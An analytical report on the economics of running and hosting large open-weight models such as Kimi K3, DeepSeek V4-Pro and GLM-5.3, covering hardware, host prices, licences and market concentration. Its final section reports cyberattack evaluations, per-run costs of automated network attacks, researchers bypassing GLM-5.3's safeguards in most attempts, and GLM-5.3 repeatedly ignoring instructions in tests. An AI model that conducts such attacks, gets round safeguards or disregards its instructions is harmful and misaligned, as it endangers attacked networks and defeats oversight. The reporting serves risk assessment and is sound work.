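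Running many agents would be far less practical, even though the Macs have plenty of memory for their caches, because batching saves little when only a few users share a sparse model. To give every user 10 tokens per second, the Macs can fetch at most 240 GB per round, about half the weights. By the same formula as for DeepSeek-V3, around 20 users would require that much. But the Macs reached only a fifth to a quarter of their theoretical speeds in the tests, so a small office would probably find the system slow with more than a handful of people using it at once. Everyone else may also have to wait while the machines process a new prompt.

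Fine-tuning is difficult too. PyTorch offers software for it, but full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per parameter, or 13 TB of memory, which is 13 times what the two Macs have. Low-rank adaptation of the 4-bit weights might fit, though training involves even more arithmetic per token than reading does. Someone who wants to change the model would do better to rent a server for a day or two.

### Whether buying makes sense

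For the price of the two Macs, a person could rent the $27-an-hour server from the V4-Pro calculations for 1,650 hours, or about 200 eight-hour workdays. That server would be much faster and could serve a whole department.

Paying a provider per token is usually cheaper still. Fernandez lists the same prices at three providers: $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output. For short questions with long answers, where output makes up most of the bill, $44,598 buys over 10 billion tokens. At 36 tokens per second, the Macs would take nine years to generate that many.

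The calculation is more favourable for agents, because a host charges for the cached history at every step. The median step in Chen and colleagues' sessions would cost 3.1 cents, nearly two-thirds of it for cached input. An owner could recover the price of the Macs in eight to 15 months by running one agent day and night, or in three to five years by running it only during normal working hours. Apple measured peak power at about 300 watts per machine when running smaller models, so electricity for the pair would add about $2 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. These are best-case figures for the Macs, and hosts' prices for a model of this quality may well fall in the meantime.

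Few people will therefore buy the machines to save money. The better reasons are privacy and control over the model, as they are for organisations that self-host at a loss. Before 2025, a lawyer or researcher who wanted these would have needed a server to run a model of this size. Now two quiet desktop computers, which together cost as much as two family cars, are enough.

### Waiting for a smaller model

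People who need a certain level of capability, rather than a particular model, can often get it for much less money by waiting. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming GPU, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models small enough for such a card with the leading models of any kind, using two exams, an index that combines several benchmarks, and a ranking based on users' preferences. It measured how long after a frontier model's release a small model matched its score. On the combined index, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which has about 30 billion parameters, scored 53 less than eight months later. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, almost level with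 o1's 75%, but a newer frontier model, GPT-5, scored 85% that August.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A small model might match o1 on exam questions and still do worse on a long, messy programming task unlike anything in the tests. The ranking by users is harder to optimise for. In that ranking, the same Qwen model scored between Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and o1 from December, a lag of about eight or nine months. But users who compare short answers may not notice weaknesses that appear only in longer work.

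The estimate is also over a year old, and small models have kept improving. Some developers now make them for personal use. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained on the outputs of the larger Muse. Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for private work such as coding and document analysis, and its Apache 2.0 licence has none of Muse Spark Open's commercial limits. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta reduced the model's memory needs from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, small enough in most cases for a single consumer graphics card, and found "minimal to no degradation on agentic tasks" from storing the weights in 4 bits.

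The lag is shorter for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months and a May 2026 estimate of four months. The second estimate covers the period since January and uses Epoch AI's own capabilities index, on which the best open models were eight points behind on average. These figures describe models such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which mostly need a server or a cluster.

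If the 2025 estimates are right that the best open models were three months behind and the best for a gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind, the owner of the card was roughly three to nine months behind the owner of a server. Epoch AI made the two estimates in different ways, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. An earlier estimate for open models of any size was 5 to 22 months, which includes the full range of 6 to 12 months for a single card.

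The lag also varies between tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Someone who relies on a small model for one of these tasks may therefore have to wait longer than the overall averages suggest.

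## The companies that host open-weight models for others

People who run a large open-weight model themselves usually pay more per token than a host would charge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2025 that because large models need hosting anyway, it hardly matters whether they are open. The market for Kimi K3 supports his premise better than his conclusion, because most users probably do need a host but can choose among about 20, and the cheapest charges around a third of Moonshot's price for agent use.

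### The "red herring" argument

Amodei made the argument on the Big Technology Podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025) after the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, asked whether customers might drop Anthropic's models once open ones were good enough.

Programmers can read open-source code and build on each other's improvements, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so Amodei thought open weights lacked much of the usual benefit of openness. "I've actually always seen it as a red herring," he said. When DeepSeek released a model, he cared whether it was better than Anthropic's at the tasks that mattered, not whether people could download it.

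Amodei then argued that openness makes no difference because "ultimately you have to host it on the cloud", and large models are hard to run. When Kantrowitz suggested that an open model might be free and cheap to run, Amodei answered "It's not free", since someone has to run it and make it fast. He added that closed models on the cloud increasingly let customers do the things they might want the weights for. Customers could already fine-tune some closed models, and Anthropic was looking at ways to let them examine a model's internal activity.

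Amodei sells closed models, and he was talking about business competition, not misuse or political power. Even about competition, his conclusion requires both that users depend on hosts and that buying a hosted open model is much like buying a hosted closed one. But the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and can withdraw it, while any company with the hardware can sell an open model, within the limits of the licence.

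Recent history supports Amodei's view that quality matters most. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although its weights were free. They consider Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Vercel figures cited in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Developers could already use open models before this rise, so better models and lower prices probably explain it.

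### Kimi K3's hosts and their prices

On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts through one interface (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

By 25 November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for K3 listed 19 hosts, although Moonshot had already published the weights of a successor (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The hosts had 28 endpoints between them, because a host can list several, such as a standard one and a fast one. The table shows some of their prices per million tokens. The last column uses these to calculate the price of the median step of the coding agents that Chen and colleagues recorded, with 142,000 tokens of input, 95% of it cached,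 and 444 tokens of output.

| New input | Cached input | Output | Endpoints | Tokens per second | One agent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.276 | $0.13 | $9.60 | 1 | 111 | 2.4 cents |
| $0.153 | $0.152 | $16 | 1 | 92 | 2.9 cents |
| $1.85 | $0.185 | $9.50 | 1 | 22 | 4.2 cents |
| $3 | $0.30 | $15 | 10 | 36 to 150 | 6.8 cents |
| $4.50 | $0.45 | $22.50 | 3 | 61 to 74 | 10.3 cents |

The most expensive endpoints charge over four times as much as the cheapest for the same step. A higher price doesn't reliably mean more speed. The fastest endpoint charges the same price as Moonshot, and the three that charge 50% more run at half its speed or less. At 150 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take just over two minutes, compared with 15 minutes on the slowest endpoint.

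Most of the hosts that can be identified are American. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 11 services by name. Amazon, Baseten, Databricks, DigitalOcean, Fireworks, Modal, Parasail and Together AI are headquartered in the United States. Nebius is Dutch, and Moonshot itself is Chinese. A company's servers may be outside its home country, which matters to customers whose legal obligations cover where they process data. OpenRouter offers a service that keeps requests within the European Union, but K3 isn't available through it. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) lists Moonshot's own OpenRouter service under Singapore.

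### What identical prices show

Ten of the 28 endpoints charge the same price as Moonshot. Artificial Analysis lists the same average price for Moonshot, Baseten and Databricks, $2.31 per million tokens.

Competition is unlikely to have pushed the hosts' matching prices down as far as their costs allow. At Moonshot's prices, the agent step above brings in $0.48 per million tokens, counting input and output together. SemiAnalysis estimated that the very largest owners of B300s spend $0.10 on hardware for the same number of tokens. A host also has to pay staff and cover idle hours, but it would still have a lot of room to cut prices.

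Hosts may simply copy the developer's price, which customers already know. Or their agreements with Moonshot may set a minimum price or a fee per token, which would keep prices up. The older Kimi K2.6 helps separate these explanations, because Moonshot didn't yet require such agreements. TokenMonopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, a price tracker that names no authors, compares 22 sellers of that model on one monthly workload. Seven charge exactly as much as Moonshot, eleven charge less and three charge more. So prices cluster around the developer's even without agreements, though agreements could still be adding to the clustering for K3.

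Customers can also pay very different amounts at hosts with identical list prices. OpenRouter publishes an effective input price, which accounts for how much of the input each endpoint had in its cache. Among the ten endpoints at Moonshot's price, it ranged from $0.45 to $2.22 per million tokens, because the cache covered 95% of the input at one endpoint and 29% at another. Some of that difference may come from the customers' requests, since a host can't reuse anything if every request is new. But a developer choosing a host for an agent would learn more from the cache figures than from the list prices.

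Customers' choices are better evidence of competition than prices alone. On OpenRouter, the nine endpoints that charged $0.45 or less for new input handled 59% of K3's tokens, while the ten at Moonshot's price handled 34%. Even the cheapest endpoint in the table brings in $0.17 per million tokens on the agent step, more than the largest owners' hardware costs, so its host isn't necessarily selling at a loss.

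### Who may host Kimi K3

DeepSeek releases its V4 models under the MIT licence, so any company may sell access to them without asking. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives similar permissions to use, change and sell the model, but adds conditions for large hosts and large products.

The main condition applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that it gives others access to a language model, for inference or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue from all sources over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The condition also covers fine-tuned and other modified versions of K3.

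The licence exempts several kinds of use from this condition:

- a company's internal use, if it doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to outsiders
- products that merely contain K3 as part of a specific feature
- services that only relay requests to other companies' models, as OpenRouter does

Kimi K3's licence also requires any commercial product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Willison notes that Kimi K2's licence had a similar rule but no rule about hosts. Customers who get K3 from Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners" needn't display the name, which gives large customers a reason to prefer those partners.

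Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A server with eight B300s running coding agents on K3 would earn about $84 an hour at Moonshot's prices, or $736,000 a year running nonstop. At that rate, even a start-up that sold only K3 would reach the threshold with about 27 such servers, or 217 GPUs. That is only about three and a half times the smallest system Moonshot recommends, so a host can't grow far without Moonshot's consent.

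The licence doesn't seem to have kept many companies from hosting K3 so far. K3 had 19 hosts on OpenRouter in late November, while the comparison sites listed 22 each for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. K3 needs more expensive servers than either, which alone could explain the difference. Moonshot has good reasons to let other companies host K3. It is short of GPUs, and Scientific American notes that US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Interconnected also expects Moonshot to receive a share of the hosts' revenue, whereas its earlier licences let the hosts keep it all.

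The bigger change is that large hosts of K3 now depend on an agreement that Moonshot might end or decline to renew, whereas a company that sells V4-Pro needs nothing further from DeepSeek. Interconnected adds that such contracts would give the US government a clearer target if it wanted to restrict Chinese models.

Hosts can add their own restrictions. Databricks's terms for Kimi models forbid customers from using the models or their outputs to build or improve anything that competes with those models. K3's licence has no such rule, so someone who downloads the weights may train a competing model on K3's answers.

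### How concentrated hosting is

No single source shows who processes the world's open-weight tokens. The table sets out what four of them measure.

| Source | What it measures | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | K3 tokens by endpoint, 25 November | Largest endpoint has 14.4%, top five have 50% | Hosts' direct customers, Moonshot's own app, self-hosting, most use in China |
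| Cloutier and colleagues | Fireworks' total volume, August | Over 40 trillion tokens a day | Which models they came from, other hosts, self-hosting |
| Gillin, citing Vercel | Open-weight share of one gateway's tokens, August | 56% | Which hosts ran the models, everyone who doesn't use the gateway |
| Vantage | Moonshot's own K3 sales on OpenRouter, July to October | About 34 billion tokens (estimate) | Moonshot's direct sales and app |

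On OpenRouter alone, K3 hosting is not very concentrated. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and 500 if 20 companies share it equally. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For K3's 28 endpoints, the index is about 750. That figure is too low because it treats each endpoint as a separate host, when some belong to the same host. OpenRouter's shares don't show which ones do. If no host has more than two endpoints, the most concentrated arrangement would pair the largest endpoint with the second largest, the third with the fourth, and so on until 19 hosts remained. The largest host would then have 26% of the tokens, and the index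 would be about 1,480, still below 1,800.

The shares also change quickly. According to OpenRouter's figures, the largest endpoint had 19.7% on 18 November and charged $15 for output. A week later, the largest had 14.4% and charged $9.60. Customers may not have chosen to switch, because OpenRouter's software selects a host by price and speed unless they specify one.

OpenRouter's figures may not represent the wider market, because OpenRouter is small. Vantage's estimate for all of Moonshot's K3 sales there from July to October is less than a thousandth of what Fireworks processes in one day. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Fireworks' volume is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. It is also about 50 times what DeepSeek's whole service processed on the day in 2025 for which it published figures. If one host is that big, the whole market could be much more concentrated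 than OpenRouter's part of it. Nobody can calculate Fireworks' share without comparable totals for Together AI, Amazon and the Chinese cloud companies.

Use inside China is a particularly large gap in data from American gateways, because little of that traffic is likely to pass through them. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own apps serve many people there, and companies such as SiliconFlow, Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine have also hosted Kimi models.

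Self-hosted use is even harder to measure. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines has no reason to report how many tokens it generates, and download counts don't show whether anyone used the files. The claim that hosts account for most use of the largest models is therefore an inference from costs, mainly the advantage of large batches, rather than a measurement. The inference is reasonable for individuals and small firms but weaker for banks, governments and technology companies, which have the servers and the motives to run models privately.

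### Hosts, chip owners and gateways

A host can rent its accelerators from a cloud company instead of owning them, and several hosts may rent from the same one. Twenty hosts could compete hard for customers while all depending on a few cloud companies, so the concentration index could be low for hosting and high for chip ownership.

Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day, or 463 million per second. If all of them came from coding agents using K3, and each B300 handled the 6,083 tokens per second that SemiAnalysis measured, Fireworks would need about 76,000 GPUs. It probably needs fewer, because most models are smaller than K3, but only a few companies can buy or rent accelerators on anything like that scale.

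Companies that sell tokens from their own chips have an advantage over hosts that rent, since the largest owners' hardware costs are about half the rent assumed earlier. Amazon, for example, owns data centres, rents servers to other companies and sells K3 through its Bedrock service. It could use its lower costs to undercut hosts that rent from it, though it also earns money from their rent.

Other parts of the supply chain have new owners. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August for $7.5 billion, and that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, bought Hugging Face, where most people download open weights, in September for nearly $13 billion. NVIDIA could now make new models harder to find, but it couldn't take K3 or the V4 models out of circulation by deleting them from Hugging Face, because their licences let anyone who has a copy publish it elsewhere.

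### The same weights, different answers

In 2025, Moonshot found that the companies hosting its Kimi K2 model weren't all selling the same product, which makes switching hosts harder. Customers had complained about the model's tool calls, the structured messages an agent sends to make a program search, run code or open a file. If the model leaves out a required field or adds one that doesn't exist, the program may reject the call.

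Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes how the company sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with those of its own service. One measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The other is how closely a host's model agrees with Moonshot's about when to make a call:

similarity = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The model's answers vary at random, so repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged only 84%. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80%. These are some of the results from Moonshot's November 2025 test of the September 2025 version of K2.

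| Service | Similarity | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, Novita | above 80% | 100% |
| Together AI | above 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

These differences affect an agent more than a chatbot because an agent makes many calls in a row. If 72% of calls are valid and the errors are independent, the chance of ten valid calls in a row is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. Agents can usually retry a failed call, but each retry takes time and tokens.

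vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the same tests on K2 with vLLM's free serving software and at first got only 218 successful tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service. The software, rather than the weights, caused the failures. It had dropped a setting that adds a marker showing K2 where its turn begins, so K2 often just continued the user's text. It also garbled empty messages and rejected calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. With Moonshot's help, the engineer fixed most of these problems and reached about 1,000 successful calls.

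Another 318 calls were still invalid, partly because K2 sometimes tried to use tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can produce. Moonshot hadn't published the Enforcer with K2's weights, and vLLM had nothing equivalent at the time. vLLM's final score was 76%. Five of the services in Moonshot's table scored between 72% and 73%, which suggests that they too were running K2 without such a component.

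Hosts can also make a model worse by choosing the wrong settings for randomness, compressing the weights too far or cutting answers short. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, calls the differences between hosts "widespread" and warns that quality becomes harder to control as more companies run a model. Moonshot now lets hosts test new models before release, has published most of its tests and plans a public ranking. Ordinary users won't run the full set of tests, which takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each, but a large customer might do so before signing a contract.

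Moonshot competes with the hosts it tested, and it used its own service as the standard. Independent tests were more favourable to the hosts. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran three evaluations on hosted copies of several open models and found that most copies matched a reference version. The worst copies produced only about half as many output tokens as the reference, which suggests that their hosts had limited the models' reasoning.

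The K3 services that Artificial Analysis tested scored between 95% and 101% of the reference. The tests differ from Moonshot's, so this doesn't prove that hosts have improved, but K3's users probably have less to worry about than K2's did. Still, Databricks limits conversations to 205,000 tokens, a fifth of what the others allow. Moonshot's own service was the least reliable of the 11, failing on 8.8% of requests, while eight of the other ten had no failures. The comparison didn't include Wafer, Relace or inference.net, which all offer K3 on OpenRouter.

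### Whether hosting concentrates power

If most people can reach a large model only through a host, releasing the weights transfers much of the developer's control to the hosts. Someone without a server has to accept the version, settings and terms of use that a host chooses.

Customers can leave a host, and a gateway lets them do so by changing one setting. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* also advertises automatic switching when a host fails. The ability to switch protects customers from a host that raises its prices or bans them unfairly. It protects them less from a host that quietly lowers quality, because they may not notice. It does not protect them from anything that affects all the hosts at once, such as a law, a chip shortage or, in K3's case, a decision by Moonshot about its agreements.

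A stronger point in favour of open weights is that a model can remain available after its developer stops offering it. Other hosts went on selling V4-Pro after DeepSeek had stopped, whereas customers of a closed model can't get it elsewhere once its developer retires it. Hosts will still drop old models eventually, because each model needs enough customers to fill a server. Anyone who still needs a dropped model will then have to pay for a whole server. Artificial Analysis already labels K3 "deprecated" and tests it less often than before.

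Firms and states can do that. A server with eight B300s costs about $650 a day at the rent assumed earlier, which is modest for a hospital group or a ministry. The option is valuable even to organisations that never use it, because it limits what a host can demand. LLM Gateway, which earns its money from hosted models, says many teams think of the weights as insurance against changes in price or availability.

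Individuals can much less credibly threaten to leave a host and run the model themselves. The Macs needed to hold K3 cost $89,196, and a person working alone would use a rented server too little to justify the rent. So open weights spread control over the largest models to thousands of organisations that can afford a server, but hardly to individuals, who benefit mainly from competition between hosts.

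For those citizens, Amodei was right that an open model isn't free and that someone else has to run it. But the release of K3's weights changed the competition he was talking about. In July, Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay for K3. By November, 19 companies were selling it through a single gateway, and anyone choosing between K3 and one of Anthropic's models could compare Anthropic's model with the cheapest K3 offer.

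## Whether hardware costs keep large models from attackers

For hacking, the tests and prices of 2026 give little support to some writers' argument that the size of the largest open-weight models protects the public because most attackers can't afford the hardware. The argument is weaker still for biology. Criminals can buy access from the same hosts that let a small firm use Kimi K3 without owning a server, unless the hosts notice them. Hardware costs do hold back attackers who want to run the largest models in private or retrain them thoroughly.

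### The argument in steps

The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware.
2. Most would-be attackers can't afford that hardware.
3. So most would-be attackers can't use these models.
4. So publishing the weights adds little misuse.

Park (2026) applied this reasoning to K3 in *Kimi K3’s Open Weights Are Live. The Proliferation Debate Just Got Concrete*, written the week Moonshot released the model. Park calls K3's size a "natural filter" that keeps it among well-resourced actors, and calls the difficulty of hosting it "a form of governance".

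A more careful version appeared in November 2026 in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for developers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote them with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write that open weights may help a wider range of malicious actors, but that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They conclude that this risk at the frontier is "concentrated among well-resourced actors". Z.ai publishes such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the guidelines are cautious overall and recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

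Tse and colleagues also give a reason to doubt their conclusion. They divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers with one server, professional teams, and actors with resources like a model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users then don't need the skill to remove the safeguards, but they still need enough memory to run the model, and a modified copy of K3 still takes 1,561 GB. Ordinary users benefit only if the model is small enough for their own machines or if someone else runs it for them.

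An attacker can also be "well-resourced" in several ways. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The price of hardware is an obstacle only to those who lack money. A skilled hacker with a small budget and a rich group without skills each lack a resource, and a capable model helps them in different ways.

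### How well open models hack

Hardware costs matter here only if the models are good enough to help attackers. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them: GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for 70 narrow tasks and a long simulated attack.

Each narrow task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI considers 18 of them suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

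The simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

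AISI concludes from these results that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, partly because a model may stall in the attack through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking.

In July, AISI tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run websites' code. The model gets a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The table combines these results with the average scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

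| Model | Parameters | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 700 billion | 11 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 17 | 32.2% |
| Leading US closed models | undisclosed | 28.5 | 76.2% |

The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 produced no exploits of this kind for the 41 flaws, while the leading US models produced them for an average of 20. But K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

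Real networks may be harder to attack. The simulated one has no defenders, it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built a route through it. Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If K3 succeeded once in ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

The table also makes closed models look more useful to an attacker than they are. The institutes tested the US models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do. The public gets versions with those safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

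### A smaller model overtakes K3

K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking for only a few weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. That is a quarter of K3's size. According to Z.ai, all the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training.

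Several organisations have since tested its hacking skills:

- CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking in September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
- Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, found that it could build complete exploits on its own. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview because of the same ability. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two models' results as close.
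- The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

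Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but two governments' institutes also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable, even if it is still months behind the best closed models.

GLM-5.3 has twice GLM-5.2's ability to write attack code but needs no more memory. By the memory rule, its 700 billion parameters take 700 GB at 8 bits, which fits on one server with eight H200s. At 4 bits they take about 350 GB, which fits on a single $22,299 Mac Studio. Anyone who relied on K3's size as a barrier to attackers in July had a much lower barrier by September.

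Z.ai has also released the weights of a version with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 160 GB and fit on a $10,799 Mac. This version may well be worse at hacking, but it gives attackers who want privacy a cheaper option.

### What an attack run costs

AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token run of the simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

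AISI warns that its actual costs may have differed because it did not run the open models through their developers. The V4-Pro figure is out of date, because DeepSeek raised its prices in August. At the new off-peak rate, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2.20, the price if DeepSeek had already processed all of them. V4-Pro was also the less successful of the two open models AISI tested, so a cheap run may still fail.

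An attacker could instead rent a server. Suppose a run resembles the coding sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded, in which most of the input was repeated. A run of 100 million tokens would then take about 700 steps and produce about 310,000 tokens of output. V4-Pro can generate that much in under half an hour on eight B200s, and processing the new input might take another ten minutes. If the attacker's tools also need about an hour, two hours' rent should be enough.

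| How the attacker gets the model | Paid in advance | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6, from Anthropic | nothing | $85 |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | nothing | about $48 |
| Kimi K3, from the cheapest host on OpenRouter | nothing | about $17 |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | nothing | $46 |
| V4-Pro, from DeepSeek in July | nothing | $1.19 |
| V4-Pro, on a rented server | nothing | about $54 |
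| V4-Pro, on two Mac Studios | $44,598 | electricity |
| GLM-5.3, on one Mac Studio | $22,299 | electricity |

The price of hardware doesn't keep most would-be attackers from using the largest models. These models need expensive machines that most attackers can't buy, but people can use a model without buying the machine that runs it. Fifty dollars is enough for a run, and nearly anyone can afford that.

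Since success is uncertain, the cost per success is a better measure than the cost per run:

expected cost of one success = cost per run ÷ success rate

If K3 completes the simulated attack one time in ten, a success costs about $480 on average at Moonshot's prices. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 22 runs, which cost about $1,050. Against a network with competent defenders, the success rate may be so low that no realistic budget is enough, but in that case the obstacle is the model's limited ability rather than the price of GPUs.

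Attackers could always afford closed models, including Opus at $85, so the developers' safeguards and control over accounts are what keep them from using the best ones. Publishing the weights removes those controls, and the cost of hardware does not replace them.

Hardware is a real obstacle to full fine-tuning, which for V4-Pro or K3 takes a cluster that costs thousands of dollars a day. A criminal group that wanted its own specialised version of either model would have to pay for the cluster, collect training data and find people who could do the work. Making a model comply with harmful requests takes far less, and once one person has done it and shared the modified model, anyone can download it.

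### What hosts can stop

Defenders of the hardware argument can reply that a host can watch for suspicious requests, close attackers' accounts and help the police. If hardware costs push most attackers towards hosts, those attackers become easier to catch, even if they can still afford to use large models.

This is a good reason to want hosts to monitor their customers, but hosts often can't tell an attack from legitimate work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the problem. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't. Companies also pay security testers to write exploits, so a host looking at the same requests has to judge whether they are part of an attack.

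Some developers have nevertheless made their models much harder to misuse than others. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Other closed models are less secure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses for every user at once, whereas users of an open model can keep running the old version after its developer publishes a safer one.

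The number of hosts also makes it harder to keep attackers out. K3 had 19 hosts on one gateway in November, and an attacker needs only one with lax controls. Moonshot could require monitoring in its agreements with large hosts, but DeepSeek cannot require this of V4-Pro's hosts.

An attacker can also avoid hosts by renting a server. A cloud company may check who its customers are, but it doesn't normally read their models' output. Renting is an ordinary way to use these models. For its tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented H200s, B200s and B300s in the cloud. It used the 8-bit version, which Z.ai also appears to serve.

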